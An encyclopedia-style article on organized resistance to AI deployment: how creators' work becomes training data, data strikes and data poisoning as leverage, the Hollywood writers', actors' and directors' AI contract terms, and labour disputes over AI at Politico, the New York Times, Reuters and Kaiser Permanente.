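# Organized resistance to AI deployment, from strikes to data poisoning

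## What AI companies need from other people's work and cooperation

Organized resistance to AI deployment is the effort by people affected by AI systems to stop them, slow them down, or set terms for how companies build and use them. Most of it concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. This kind of software reached a mass public in late 2022 with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, writers and actors have gone on strike over generative AI, authors and artists have sued the companies that make it, and employees have refused to use it or bargained over its use. Some website owners trap the programs that copy their pages, and some artists alter their images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing.

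In 2025, Can Şimşek, a lawyer and policy researcher, and Ayşe Gizem Yasar, who teaches at LSE Law School, surveyed cases of resistance to AI in six areas: the creative industries, migration and border control, medicine, higher education, defence and security, and environmental activism. Şimşek summarized their report in *AI resistance* (2025), an article for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Sciences Po, a university in Paris, commissioned the work, according to HIIG's *From Rejection to Regulation* (2025). The people involved included artists, clinicians, and technology workers who objected to military contracts. Some feared for their jobs. Others objected to opaque or biased systems, such as those that assess the risk posed by migrants, or to unsafe ones, such as flawed diagnostic tools. The other motives were concerns about threats to democracy and the carbon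 emissions from training large models. The survey collected cases rather than polling people, so it shows the range of motives but not how common each one is.

Şimşek and Yasar count scholarly criticism and public advocacy as resistance. To assess what resistance can achieve, it is more useful to define it narrowly as deliberately withholding or spoiling something that an AI company or its customers need, in order to stop a system, slow it, or set terms. Someone who avoids chatbots merely out of dislike is not resisting in this sense. Blair Attard-Frost of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute makes a similar distinction in Computer Weekly, arguing that opting out for private reasons challenges those who govern AI only when it is part of a wider effort to change how they govern it. Quiet refusal at work is a borderline case. In *Resisting AI*, Vasconcelos (2026) studied 30 artists and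 designers in Melbourne, some of whom cultivated imperfections or went back to analogue methods as a protest. An AI company loses almost nothing when one illustrator returns to ink, but it might lose a market if people across a trade agreed to do the same.

### From a published page to a trained model

What people can withhold depends on how their work reaches a model. Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a heron on her own website, with a description in the page's code for readers who cannot see the image. A crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents, copies the page. Many developers don't crawl the web themselves and instead use Common Crawl, a free archive that holds more than 250 billion pages from 17 years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

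Other projects have searched that archive for images with descriptions attached. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started from such lists, with 2.9 billion pairs of image and text, and documented how it processed them. It first dropped small images, then those that an automatic scorer rated too low for visual appeal. Of the more than 2.8 billion pairs in its two largest sources, about 91 million, or roughly 3%, survived these two steps. Further filters removed sexual content, near-identical copies, images from known stock-photo sites such as Shutterstock and Getty, and images that probably carried a watermark. The final set, which includes some machine-made pictures, has 103.8 million images. Other AI models then wrote new captions for them, so the illustrator's own description of her heron mattered little after that.

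None of these filters checks whether she agreed. The list of stock-photo sites comes closest, but Aubin and colleagues warn that their exclusions are "not a representation of legal clearance".

The result is a training dataset, a collection of examples from which a model learns. Aubin and colleagues used theirs to train a text-to-image diffusion model. To train this kind of model, developers add random noise, which looks like static, to a picture. The model receives the noisy picture and its caption and has to predict the noise. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (about four billion in this model) that determine what it produces. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and remove noise until a new picture appears. By then, the heron drawing and a hundred million other images have slightly changed the weights.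 Models can also memorize particular pictures, especially ones that occur many times in the dataset, which is one reason developers remove duplicates.

A web article takes a similar route. Suppose a local reporter writes about the same herons, and Common Crawl copies the page. Cleaning software removes the "read more" links, the like counters and, in some pipelines, the author's name. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the later steps for a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's team sorted web pages into 24 topics and trained many small trial models on different mixtures to see which topics helped. Science and software ended up with a far larger share than they have on the web. Within each topic, an automatic quality score determined how often a page appeared. In one example, the team discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the top 5% seven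 times. The heron article might therefore be dropped or appear seven times. The reporter could check, because the Allen Institute released its data, but most developers don't release theirs.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict which token comes next. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, training adjusts the weights so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few". Olmo 3 trained this way on nearly six trillion tokens, and then on a smaller selection rich in mathematics and code. A last phase, post-training, uses sample instructions and good answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant that does what a user asks. A company can sell access to such a model or build it into office software.

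*Mage-Flow* (2026), an image model, began with about 10 billion raw pairs. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of an extra filter that cut 1.18 billion records to 513 million. The test model's score for rendering legible text inside images fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers dropped the filter. This was a single trial on an early version of the model, but it helps explain why developers keep collecting so widely.

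However, some evidence suggests that AI companies may be able to replace work that people withhold. The U.S. Copyright Office cites researchers at Cornell who trained an image model on about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences, through which owners allow reuse in advance. They reported results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2, a model whose training set was more than thirty times larger. Developers also generate some training data with other models. They need a great many pictures and pages but seldom any one person's, so an individual who withdraws has little bargaining power alone.

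### Four things that others can withhold

AI companies and their customers need four things from other people: data, skilled labour, legal permission, and willing use of the product at work.

Creators and website owners can withhold data by blocking crawlers or taking work offline, and they can spoil it by altering what the crawlers collect. Computer Weekly describes fan-fiction writers who campaign against platforms that host harvested copies of their stories, and web developers who lead crawlers into endless mazes of generated pages. Withholding data often comes too late. A page deleted today may already be in an archive, and deleting it does not change a model already trained on it.

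Labour is harder to copy in advance. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, much of US film and television production stopped. Workers inside the AI industry have some of the same power, since people still label examples and check answers for many systems. In February 2025, 339 Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) reports that it had nearly 900 members fifteen months later. These workers have less bargaining power than the writers because AI companies can hire for this work in many low-wage countries.

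Copyright owners can withhold legal permission and sue a company that uses their work without it. In the United States, much then depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent. Companies often describe their sources as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office points out that this may mean only that the material was on the internet. Books3, part of a widely used training dataset, held 196,640 books from an unauthorized source. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* list suits against Nvidia over the copying of YouTube videos and against Google over a synthetic voice that the radio presenter David Greene says is his. Legislatures can also give or refuse permission, and authors carried a book called *Don't Steal This Book* around the London Book Fair to try to influence them.

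An employer can buy an AI system and still get little from it if the staff avoid it or distrust its output. Employees can decline to use it or bargain over the conditions of its use. AI companies also depend on acceptance outside the workplace. SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that a public perception of AI as disruptive could bring restrictions or unrest and harm the company's ability to "develop, deploy or commercialize AI technologies", according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026). Prospectuses list remote dangers along with likely ones, so the warning shows that SpaceX considered the risk serious enough to disclose but is little evidence of how large it is.

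Activists have drawn up a longer list of the same sort. The AI Resist List, a database of cases that researchers and journalists launched in May 2026, starts from the claim that AI development continues through people's "active participation and tacit consent". Ruth and Meyers, who worked on the database, name nine "pillars of support" in *Tech Futures* (2026), including data, labour, adoption, policy and data centres. Data centres have met the loudest opposition so far, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). Their neighbours are contesting land, water and electricity, which is a different dispute from one over whose work goes into a model and who has to use it.

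### Better terms, protection, or an end to it

People who use the same tactic can want different things. The Writers Guild of America, the union of US screenwriters, struck for contractual limits on the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts, which studios could accept while still using AI for other purposes. An illustrator who treats her drawings with Glaze, a program that changes pixels slightly so that models learn the wrong style, wants to protect her own work. She succeeds if models cannot imitate her, even if no company notices.

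Others want to stop the technology, or at least part of it. In New Mexico, an environmental law centre sued on residents' behalf over a county's approval of Project Jupiter, a very large data centre planned for OpenAI's Stargate programme. A victory could halt that data centre but would not shut down ChatGPT. A single document can also combine aims. Molnar describes a 2025 letter, signed by more than 1,000 Amazon employees, that demanded both a say for employees in the company's AI plans and an outright end to AI for violence, surveillance or deportation.

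Distinguishing the aims of resistance matters for weighing arguments as well as for judging success. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If he is right, that is a serious objection to slowing or stopping AI. It is an objection to the screenwriters' contract or the illustrator's altered images only if those would slow AI appreciably, which someone would have to show separately. Payment can settle a dispute over terms, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the product should not exist.

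### Data leverage

The best-known account of how the public might use its control over data is *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020), which predates ChatGPT. It defines data leverage as the power that comes from "computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". A group exerts this power by using data to harm a company's technology, threatening to do so, or helping a competitor. The paper describes three tactics.

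A data strike, in which people withhold or delete their data, carries the least legal risk. It is limited by diminishing returns, because a system trained on data from millions of people performs almost as well after a few thousand leave. The strikers are usually the first to notice any damage, because their own recommendations get worse. A model can also keep what it learned from data that has since been deleted, though regulators can order companies to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its facial recognition models along with the customer photographs used to develop them.

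Data poisoning means supplying false or altered data so that a model learns the wrong thing. A small group with the right skills can do a lot of damage this way, and could in principle offer the "antidote" in exchange for a concession. But poisoning involves deception, may be illegal, and can harm bystanders. Vandalizing Wikipedia to hurt the companies that train on it, for example, would also hurt Wikipedia's readers. Vincent and colleagues note that if the company finds the poisoned data and throws it out, the poisoners have in effect held a data strike.

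The third tactic, conscious data contribution, is to deliberately give data to a competitor. Diminishing returns help here, because a small competitor gains most from its first contributors. Earlier work by members of the group suggested that about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of its best possible performance. However, a competitor with good data may still lack the money to compete, and the tactic is no use to people who think every version of a technology is harmful.

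The framework rests largely on simulations, machine-learning experiments and studies of people who leave social media. Vincent and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether companies change course under such pressure. They also wrote mainly about ratings, clicks and posts, which people can stop producing, whereas generative AI draws heavily on work that people published for other reasons and often need to keep public.

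*A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (Vincent, 2026) updates the argument after QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI whose organizers claimed 1.5 million participants by early March 2026. Use of Claude, Anthropic's rival chatbot, seemed to rise at the same time, so some users may have been striking against one company and contributing to another. Vincent treats these as noisy signals. He thinks larger training sets have made it harder than ever for a small group to damage a model's general abilities, but that switching between chatbots has become easy and some specialists have gained influence. As companies push general-purpose models into narrower fields, they need experts who can supply good examples and judge the answers, and some fields may have only ten such people. Vincent expects companies to respond with licensed and synthetic data, which would shift leverage towards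 whoever holds the data that remains scarce.

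## Strikes by writers and actors, and the contracts they produced

In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and its actors for 118, and both returned to work with contract terms on AI. A strike costs the employer money every day until the two sides sign an agreement, and the rules in that agreement still bind the employer after the strike ends. If a studio breaks a term, the union can file a grievance and then take the claim to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides have agreed in advance to accept.

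### Why the studios had to bargain

Few other workers could have done the same. Hollywood's major studios, streaming services and production companies negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* explains. A strike therefore affects nearly all the large employers at once, and the settlement covers them too. The memorandum of agreement containing the Writers Guild of America's current contract (WGA, 2026) lists hundreds of companies, from Columbia Pictures to Amazon Studios.

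A strike also stops the work at once, since nobody can copy a script that hasn't been written yet. Late-night comedy shows, which need new jokes every day, went off the air as soon as the writers' strike began.

A union contract also prevents actors from competing for parts by accepting worse terms. An unknown actor who refuses on her own to let a studio scan her body may lose the part to someone who agrees. If the union's contract sets the terms for scanning, those terms are the minimum for every actor, though a star with a good agent can still negotiate better ones.

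By the guild's own estimate, conceding would have cost the studios little. As of August 2023, it put the annual cost of all its demands at $72 million for Disney, or 0.088% of revenue, and $65 million for Netflix, or 0.206% (WGA, *Negotiations Update*, 2023). Money was not the studios' only concern. They have long resisted contract terms for technology with no record of use, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* traces the 2023 deadlock over AI to that reluctance.

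### What the writers won in 2023

Just before the strike, the guild published a chart of its proposals and the studios' replies. It had proposed that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that AI output could not serve as source material, and that nobody could train AI on work written under the contract. The studios rejected this and offered "annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology", according to the chart as quoted by LMU, a university in Los Angeles. They responded similarly to a demand about unpaid rewriting, offering meetings to educate executives (WGA, 2023).

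After 113 days of the strike, the AMPTP had improved its offer. Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* reported that it now promised writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI produced part of a script. The guild rejected the whole package, and its members did not return to work until 27 September, with terms that gave them most of the first two demands.

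The central term concerns what counts as writing. *Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's guide to members' rights, states that AI is not a writer and that its output is not "literary material", the contract's name for scripts, outlines and similar work. This matters if a studio generates a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it. A rewrite pays less than an original script, and the first writer on a project has a stronger claim to screen credit and to later payments, such as those for sequels. Under the rule, the hired writer counts as the first writer, so the studio cannot treat the software's draft as the original and pay only for a rewrite.

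The studio may still generate the draft, but the rule removes most of the financial reason to do so, and it is easier to enforce than a ban on private experiments with a chatbot. A company must also tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI. Writers may use AI themselves if the company consents, but the company can't require them to.

The two sides did not resolve their disagreement over using writers' work to train AI. According to the WGA's summary of the 2023 terms, the guild "reserves the right to assert" that such use breaches the contract or the law. This stopped the studios from arguing later that the guild had given up an existing right by signing, but it gave writers no new one.

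The Directors Guild of America (DGA) did not strike in 2023 and still won explicit language against delegating directors' creative work to generative AI. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* calls it the first such language in Hollywood. A union can therefore win a rule on AI without striking, although the directors settled while the writers were on strike, and the studios had a strong reason to avoid a second dispute.

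### Digital replicas and the actors' strike

A studio that reuses a writer's style must still produce a script, but actors worried that a studio with a good enough copy of an actor could put her in scenes she never performed. Contracts call such a copy a digital replica, meaning an AI-generated likeness or voice of a real, identifiable performer. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 performers and other media workers, went on strike in July 2023. Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland, its president and chief negotiator, called off the strike in November.

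The resulting contract distinguishes replicas by how a producer obtains them. An employment-based replica is a copy the producer makes in connection with work it hired the actor to do. An independently created replica is one for which the actor has no employment arrangement on the production, such as a copy she made herself and licenses out. Both require the actor's consent. If the producer uses an employment-based replica in the same film, it pays the actor for the days she would have worked in person.

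The consent rules had wide exceptions. A producer could use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, as long as the result stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The producer could also make the actor appear to speak another language without the actor's consent. To use a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that is not a replica of anyone, the producer only had to notify the union and bargain with it. Members approved the contract with 78.33% of the vote on a turnout of 38.15%, according to SAG-AFTRA.

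The contract did not restrict training AI on actors' performances. The union's first such restrictions came in its 2025 advertising contracts, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information* (2025). Advertisers need consent to train AI on performers' data. If they use a replica to generate a performance, they must pay one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual payments for holding and using the advertisement.

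### Video games and the British vote on scanning

Video game performers work under a separate contract with different employers, and they began their own strike over AI in July 2024. One dispute was over old recordings. According to a comparison of the two sides' positions that SAG-AFTRA (2025) published during the strike, the union asked for protection "regardless of when the underlying performances were rendered", while the developers proposed to protect only work done after the new agreement. A large games company may hold years of recorded dialogue, and the developers' proposal would have let it build replicas from that archive without following the new rules.

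This strike was also less complete than the one in film and television, partly because the union chose to let any developer that accepted its terms keep working. After nine months, it had signed such agreements for more than 195 games, SAG-AFTRA (2025) reported. Performers could still earn money, and the companies that held out faced smaller rivals making games on the union's terms. Members ratified a settlement in July 2025, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, an account of the deal by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

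In December 2025, members of the British performers' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in an indicative ballot that they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set. Equity was then negotiating with Pact, the trade body for British producers. An indicative ballot tests members' willingness to act, but a British union must hold a formal postal ballot before its members can refuse work with legal protection.

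An actor gives up less by refusing a scan than by walking off a production, since she can go on performing. But refusing may soon give her little leverage, because producers can now build a replica from footage shot for the film itself, without scanning anyone. SAG-AFTRA negotiated a clause about this in 2026.

### The 2026 contracts

Neither writers nor actors went on strike in 2026. The writers settled first, with a contract that runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The WGA (2026) announced in April that members had approved it by 4,282 votes to 456. The contract keeps the AI rules from 2023 and adds one about training.

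Under the new clause, a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks. The discussion can include payment for writers, "if any". The duty applies only if the company is paid, the buyer is "non-affiliated", and the buyer wants to train a commercially available system that is open to the public and creates new outputs. The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, on request, about their own use of AI. The guild had asked for a ban on training in 2023, but three years later it obtained only notice and a further right to meet.

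RedShark News suggests that the writers traded AI enforcement for money for their health plan. The WGA's summary calls the health fund "a key focus" and projects at least $321 million in extra contributions, $280 million of it new money from the companies. This is consistent with a trade but doesn't prove there was one, because the studios might have refused to pay for AI training no matter what the guild gave up.

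The actors' contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it, compared with about 30% in 2023. Low turnout can reflect either contentment or resignation, so the result is weaker evidence of support than the 91% figure suggests.

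Much of the new contract closes gaps in the replica rules. The table below follows the union's summary, reproduced in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Residuals are payments performers receive when a studio reuses their work.

| What the producer does | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a replica from the film's own footage, without a scan | No explicit rule | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
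| Alters a performance to fit the script | No new consent needed | No new consent needed, but only a script that the actor had received by her last day on the scene counts |
| Uses an independently created replica | Consent and benefit-fund contributions; fee open to negotiation | Consent, at least the minimum day rate, and residuals where a human performance would earn them |
| Dubs the actor into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |

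Other clauses are new. A producer needs an "articulable business reason" to ask for a scan, though it does not have to volunteer it. It must limit access to replicas and make reasonable efforts to protect them from theft. A producer that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer treats the replica, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same rules in writing. Producers may use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans only for purposes related to the film or for security on set. They may not use a child's replica in nude or sexual scenes.

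During a strike, a producer may not use an actor's replica if the use requires her consent and she could refuse to work. This clause prevents producers from weakening a strike by using copies of the strikers to finish a film.

The actors' clause on training resembles the writers'. A producer that licenses performances to an outside AI company for money must notify the union and, if asked, "meet to discuss the license, including remuneration, if any".

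The directors ratified a four-year contract in June. *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (Nolan and Hollander, 2026) announces the result but gives no vote count. The DGA (2026) lists the main AI terms as a renewed rule that a person must do directors' work, a director's control over AI-generated footage, and a training programme in AI skills that employers pay for. *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (DGA, 2026) says that "footage is footage", meaning that the director stays in charge whether a camera or a computer makes the shot. This rule does not reduce how much AI footage a studio makes, so it does not help camera operators or extras.

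The directors' contract may place a slightly stronger duty on studios over training licences. A news report, *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, describes an agreement to meet the guild and "to bargain about any potential compensation", and treats this as consistent with the other two unions' terms. The writers' contract, however, only requires studios to meet and discuss. Under US labour law, an employer with a duty to bargain must negotiate in good faith towards an agreement, but that duty does not oblige a studio to pay anything. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three contracts, describes the directors' clause more cautiously, as a transparency obligation.

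### Casting a synthetic pharmacist

The new rules on synthetic performers respond to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. To see how they work, suppose a thriller has a pharmacist who appears in four scenes, and the producer would rather generate him with AI than hire an actor.

The rules apply if generative AI creates the pharmacist, viewers would take him for a real actor, he is not recognizable as any particular person, and no human supplies his voice. If the producer hires an actor to speak the lines, the pharmacist seems to fall outside the definition, although the voice actor would still work under the contract.

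A producer who wants a synthetic performer to play a pharmacist must notify the union and bargain. The producer must show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. That is difficult to show for a character who hands over prescriptions. If the pharmacist also has to run through a burning shop, the producer could argue that the scene is too dangerous to film. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told TheWrap that the union would then ask why a replica of a member could not do it, since that member would have given consent and received pay. The producer would have a better case if the pharmacist were an android, because Crabtree-Ireland accepts that a synthetic character might justify a synthetic performer.

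The contract doesn't settle whether saving money, the obvious motive, counts as "significant additional value". The two sides did not agree on a definition of the term, according to TheWrap. A union lawyer would point out that the value must go to the motion picture rather than to its budget. A studio lawyer might answer that the savings paid for improvements to the picture.

If the two sides can't agree, the union can take the producer to arbitration. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration together to take about a month, a delay that is expensive for a production that has already booked its stages and crew. The union has no veto, but it can seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned for the part.

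The studios state only that they "do not intend" to give a human part to a synthetic performer that adds no such value, which is weaker than the ban headlines suggest. A statement of intent is normally hard to enforce because people can change their minds, but the contract expressly allows the union to take violations to arbitration.

SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for something simpler, which people in the industry called the "Tilly tax": a payment into a union fund equal to the wage a human would have received. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP found it unacceptable because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The tax would have removed the saving on the actor's wage every time, whereas arbitration removes it only if the union finds out, brings a claim and wins enough. If damages were three times an actor's fee, a producer that thought it had an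 even chance of losing would expect to pay one and a half fees, so casting a human would be cheaper. If it thought the chance was one in four, it would expect to pay only three-quarters of a fee, and the delay would have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

Crabtree-Ireland regards the uncertainty as an advantage. A company that uses a synthetic performer is "taking a risk", he said, because an arbitrator may disagree with it about the value. His argument is plausible while no studio wants to be the test case. It becomes less plausible once arbitrators have ruled a few times and studios can estimate what a loss would cost, or if arbitrators decide that a modest artistic reason is enough.

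### What the contracts leave out

The contracts bind only the companies that signed them, and AI developers such as OpenAI did not. If one of these developers trains on scripts it found online, no studio has granted a licence, so the duty to notify the union does not arise. Amazon's studio signed the writers' contract, but Amazon also develops AI models. Transferring scripts from one part of the company to the other would probably not count as a licence to a "non-affiliated third party", so the studio would not have to notify the union. If the guild suspected such training, it could ask about it at one of the twice-yearly meetings and could still argue that it breaches the contract.

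The unions cannot control AI training through their contracts, so they have turned to other means of influencing developers. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work, since the studios usually own the copyright in the scripts. In October 2026 it joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. It has also backed bills that would make developers disclose what they train on, and SAG-AFTRA has lobbied for the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on unauthorized digital replicas.

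Enforcement starts with someone noticing a breach. The WGA asks members to report employers who ask them to use AI or give them AI-generated material. A writer can report a producer who admits that a draft came from a chatbot, but may never know if the producer retypes the draft and presents it as his own notes. Digital replicas of actors are somewhat easier to police because actors can recognize their own faces.

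In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA also filed a charge with the US labour board over an AI-generated Darth Vader voice in the game *Fortnite*, alleging that a subsidiary of Epic Games had replaced performers' work without bargaining. The family of James Earl Jones, who originated the voice, had agreed to its use, but the union's complaint was about the other actors who might have had the job.

Timing may be the hardest limit to get around. Both the writers and the actors accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three. RedShark News reports that preventing a repeat of the 2023 strikes was the studios' top priority in every negotiation. SAG-AFTRA cannot call a strike over AI until 2030, and some of its members object that AI is changing too fast for that. They have a point, since Tilly Norwood became an issue within two years of the 2023 contract. If synthetic performers spread in 2027, the union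 can bargain and arbitrate case by case, but it can't strike for a better rule. The video game agreement ends in 2028, so performers there may be able to strike sooner.

The unions reply that a contract does not fix everything for four years. Crabtree-Ireland describes the actors' terms as many small and medium-sized pieces that together amount to "a fundamental improvement". Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, expects bargaining over individual films to give both sides experience they can use to write firmer rules in the next contract. That depends on producers openly proposing synthetic performers, but the prospect of damages and a month's delay may discourage them from doing so.

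The writers' contract expires on 1 May 2030 and the actors' on 30 June, so the two unions could strike at the same time again, as they did for more than two months in 2023. Arbitration may not be available for disputes that arise between the end of one contract and the start of the next. When the actors' earlier contract expired in 2023, so did its arbitration clause, and SAG-AFTRA warned members that it could not arbitrate later claims without a separate agreement.

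## Refusal and bargaining over AI in other workplaces

Few workers outside Hollywood can stop a whole industry, and only about one in ten US employees belongs to a union. Those with a union contract can file a grievance, which costs little and can lead to an arbitrator's order against the employer, but only if the employer has broken a rule already in the contract. A strike cuts off the employer's output, and in a hospital it also affects patients. Public refusal, such as an open letter or a sit-in, can damage a company's reputation and make it harder to keep staff it cannot easily replace.

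An employee can also quietly ignore the office chatbot. That puts pressure on the manager who must justify paying for it, and eventually on the company that sells it. But because she makes no demand, her employer may not know that she objects or what would change her mind.

### Newsrooms

Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first contract in 2024. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then put AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its home page without having an editor check them. It also gave paying subscribers Capitol AI Report-Builder, a tool that produced 500-word policy reports citing Politico journalists' work, which no editor checked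 either.

The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, but the summaries appeared again during the vice-presidential debate that October. An arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports, and found that Politico had introduced both without notice or bargaining. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, also relies on the union for these findings. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, as the union announced in The NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

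The journalists got both tools withdrawn, which is more than their contract guaranteed. If Politico had given notice, bargained and assigned an editor, it could probably have launched similar products lawfully. Getting a ruling under the clause also took 15 months, a long time for an AI product.

The New York Times Guild, which represents more than 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff, has been trying to get AI rules into its contract. Isaac Aronow, an associate editor on the bargaining committee, explains its demands in The NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*. He receives a percentage if the Times licenses one of his articles in Brazil, but nothing if it licenses the whole archive for AI training. The union wants a share of the income from AI licensing, a ban on digital replicas of staff, and disclosure to readers when AI has generated text.

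Aronow says the company struck out the entire proposal and offered a discussion committee, although one already existed and he co-chaired it. Marc Lacey, a managing editor, replied that the Times had since agreed not to make replicas without permission. He considers it "imprudent" to put further restrictions in a contract while the technology is changing so fast, and argues that licensing income already pays for journalism and well-paid jobs. The speed of change is a fair objection to detailed rules that last for years, but a weaker one to having any rules, because a contract can let both sides reopen its AI terms every year.

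Hundreds of Times employees joined an email campaign that scheduled a new message to management every minute. In September 2026, with the contract still unsettled, members handed out fliers outside the company's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala Over AI*). These actions embarrass a newspaper without stopping publication.

Reuters journalists threatened to strike after management rejected their proposals for human oversight of AI-generated content, compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a share of licensing revenue, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). On 16 November, nearly 96% of the unit voted and 94% of those voters authorized a strike, so about nine in ten of all members were in favour. Three weeks later, the two sides had a tentative deal with a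 12% wage rise and AI guardrails, Lindsay reported in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (2026). The threat probably helped, but the dispute was also about pay and performance ratings, so we cannot tell from the deal how much the journalists would have given up for AI terms alone.

Employers may concede first on the work readers care about most, since readers would notice a machine-written article sooner than a machine-edited one. The Seattle Times has agreed not to use AI to interview sources or write stories, but its union says copy editors and photographers remain unprotected (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*).

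### Therapists and nurses at Kaiser

On 18 March 2026, about 2,400 therapists, social workers and psychologists at Kaiser Permanente, a health system that both insures and treats its members, held a one-day strike in Northern California. More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined them. According to Insurance Journal's *2,400 Kaiser Mental Health Professionals Strike in California Over AI Concerns* (2026), Kaiser was not using AI for therapy at the time, but the therapists' union feared that it would once the software was good enough. The union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, went further in *2400 Kaiser mental health therapists to strike on Wednesday March 18* (2026), accusing Kaiser of already using AI "to replace the work of therapists".

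In a message to staff two days before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) replied that AI "does not make care decisions" and that it had increased its licensed mental health clinicians in the region by 25% in five years. The growth is good evidence that AI had not reduced the number of therapists, but weaker evidence that it would not do so during the new contract. Working conditions could also worsen without job losses. Emma Olsen, a psychiatrist and union steward, said management wanted to cut the time therapists spend on notes and patients' messages so that they would see more people "back to back".

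The strike did not produce a contract. The union rejected a Kaiser proposal on AI. In June, Kaiser Permanente (2026) announced that the two sides would go to mediation, in which a neutral person helps them look for a settlement but cannot impose one. Kaiser Permanente's *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) gave the dates as 11 to 14 August.

The union also told state regulators that Kaiser was screening patients with an algorithm and no clinician's oversight, which the union says is illegal (CalMatters, *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, 2026). San Francisco's supervisors then passed a resolution urging Kaiser to limit AI in mental health care (Gokhale, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*, 2026). The resolution is only a request, but state regulators have more power. In 2023 Kaiser agreed to a $200 million settlement with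 the state over violations of mental health law.

Kaiser had already agreed terms on AI with another group of unions, the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other staff. Their agreement, *AI and Technology* (2025), commits both sides to using AI to improve care and calls "human touch" essential to care. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, employees are to have a say at every stage, from choosing the problem to designing the tool and training people to use it. A small senior task force sets the strategy, while thousands of teams on wards and in clinics suggest problems that AI might solve.

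The Alliance's members went on strike for five weeks in California and Hawaii before ratifying their contracts in April 2026 (Kaiser Permanente, 2026), but the strike cannot explain the AI text, which dates from August 2025. A more likely explanation is the long history of formal cooperation between Kaiser and these unions. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) presents the deal as a model. Kochan also co-wrote a 2009 book about that cooperation, so he knows the case well but is not an outsider.

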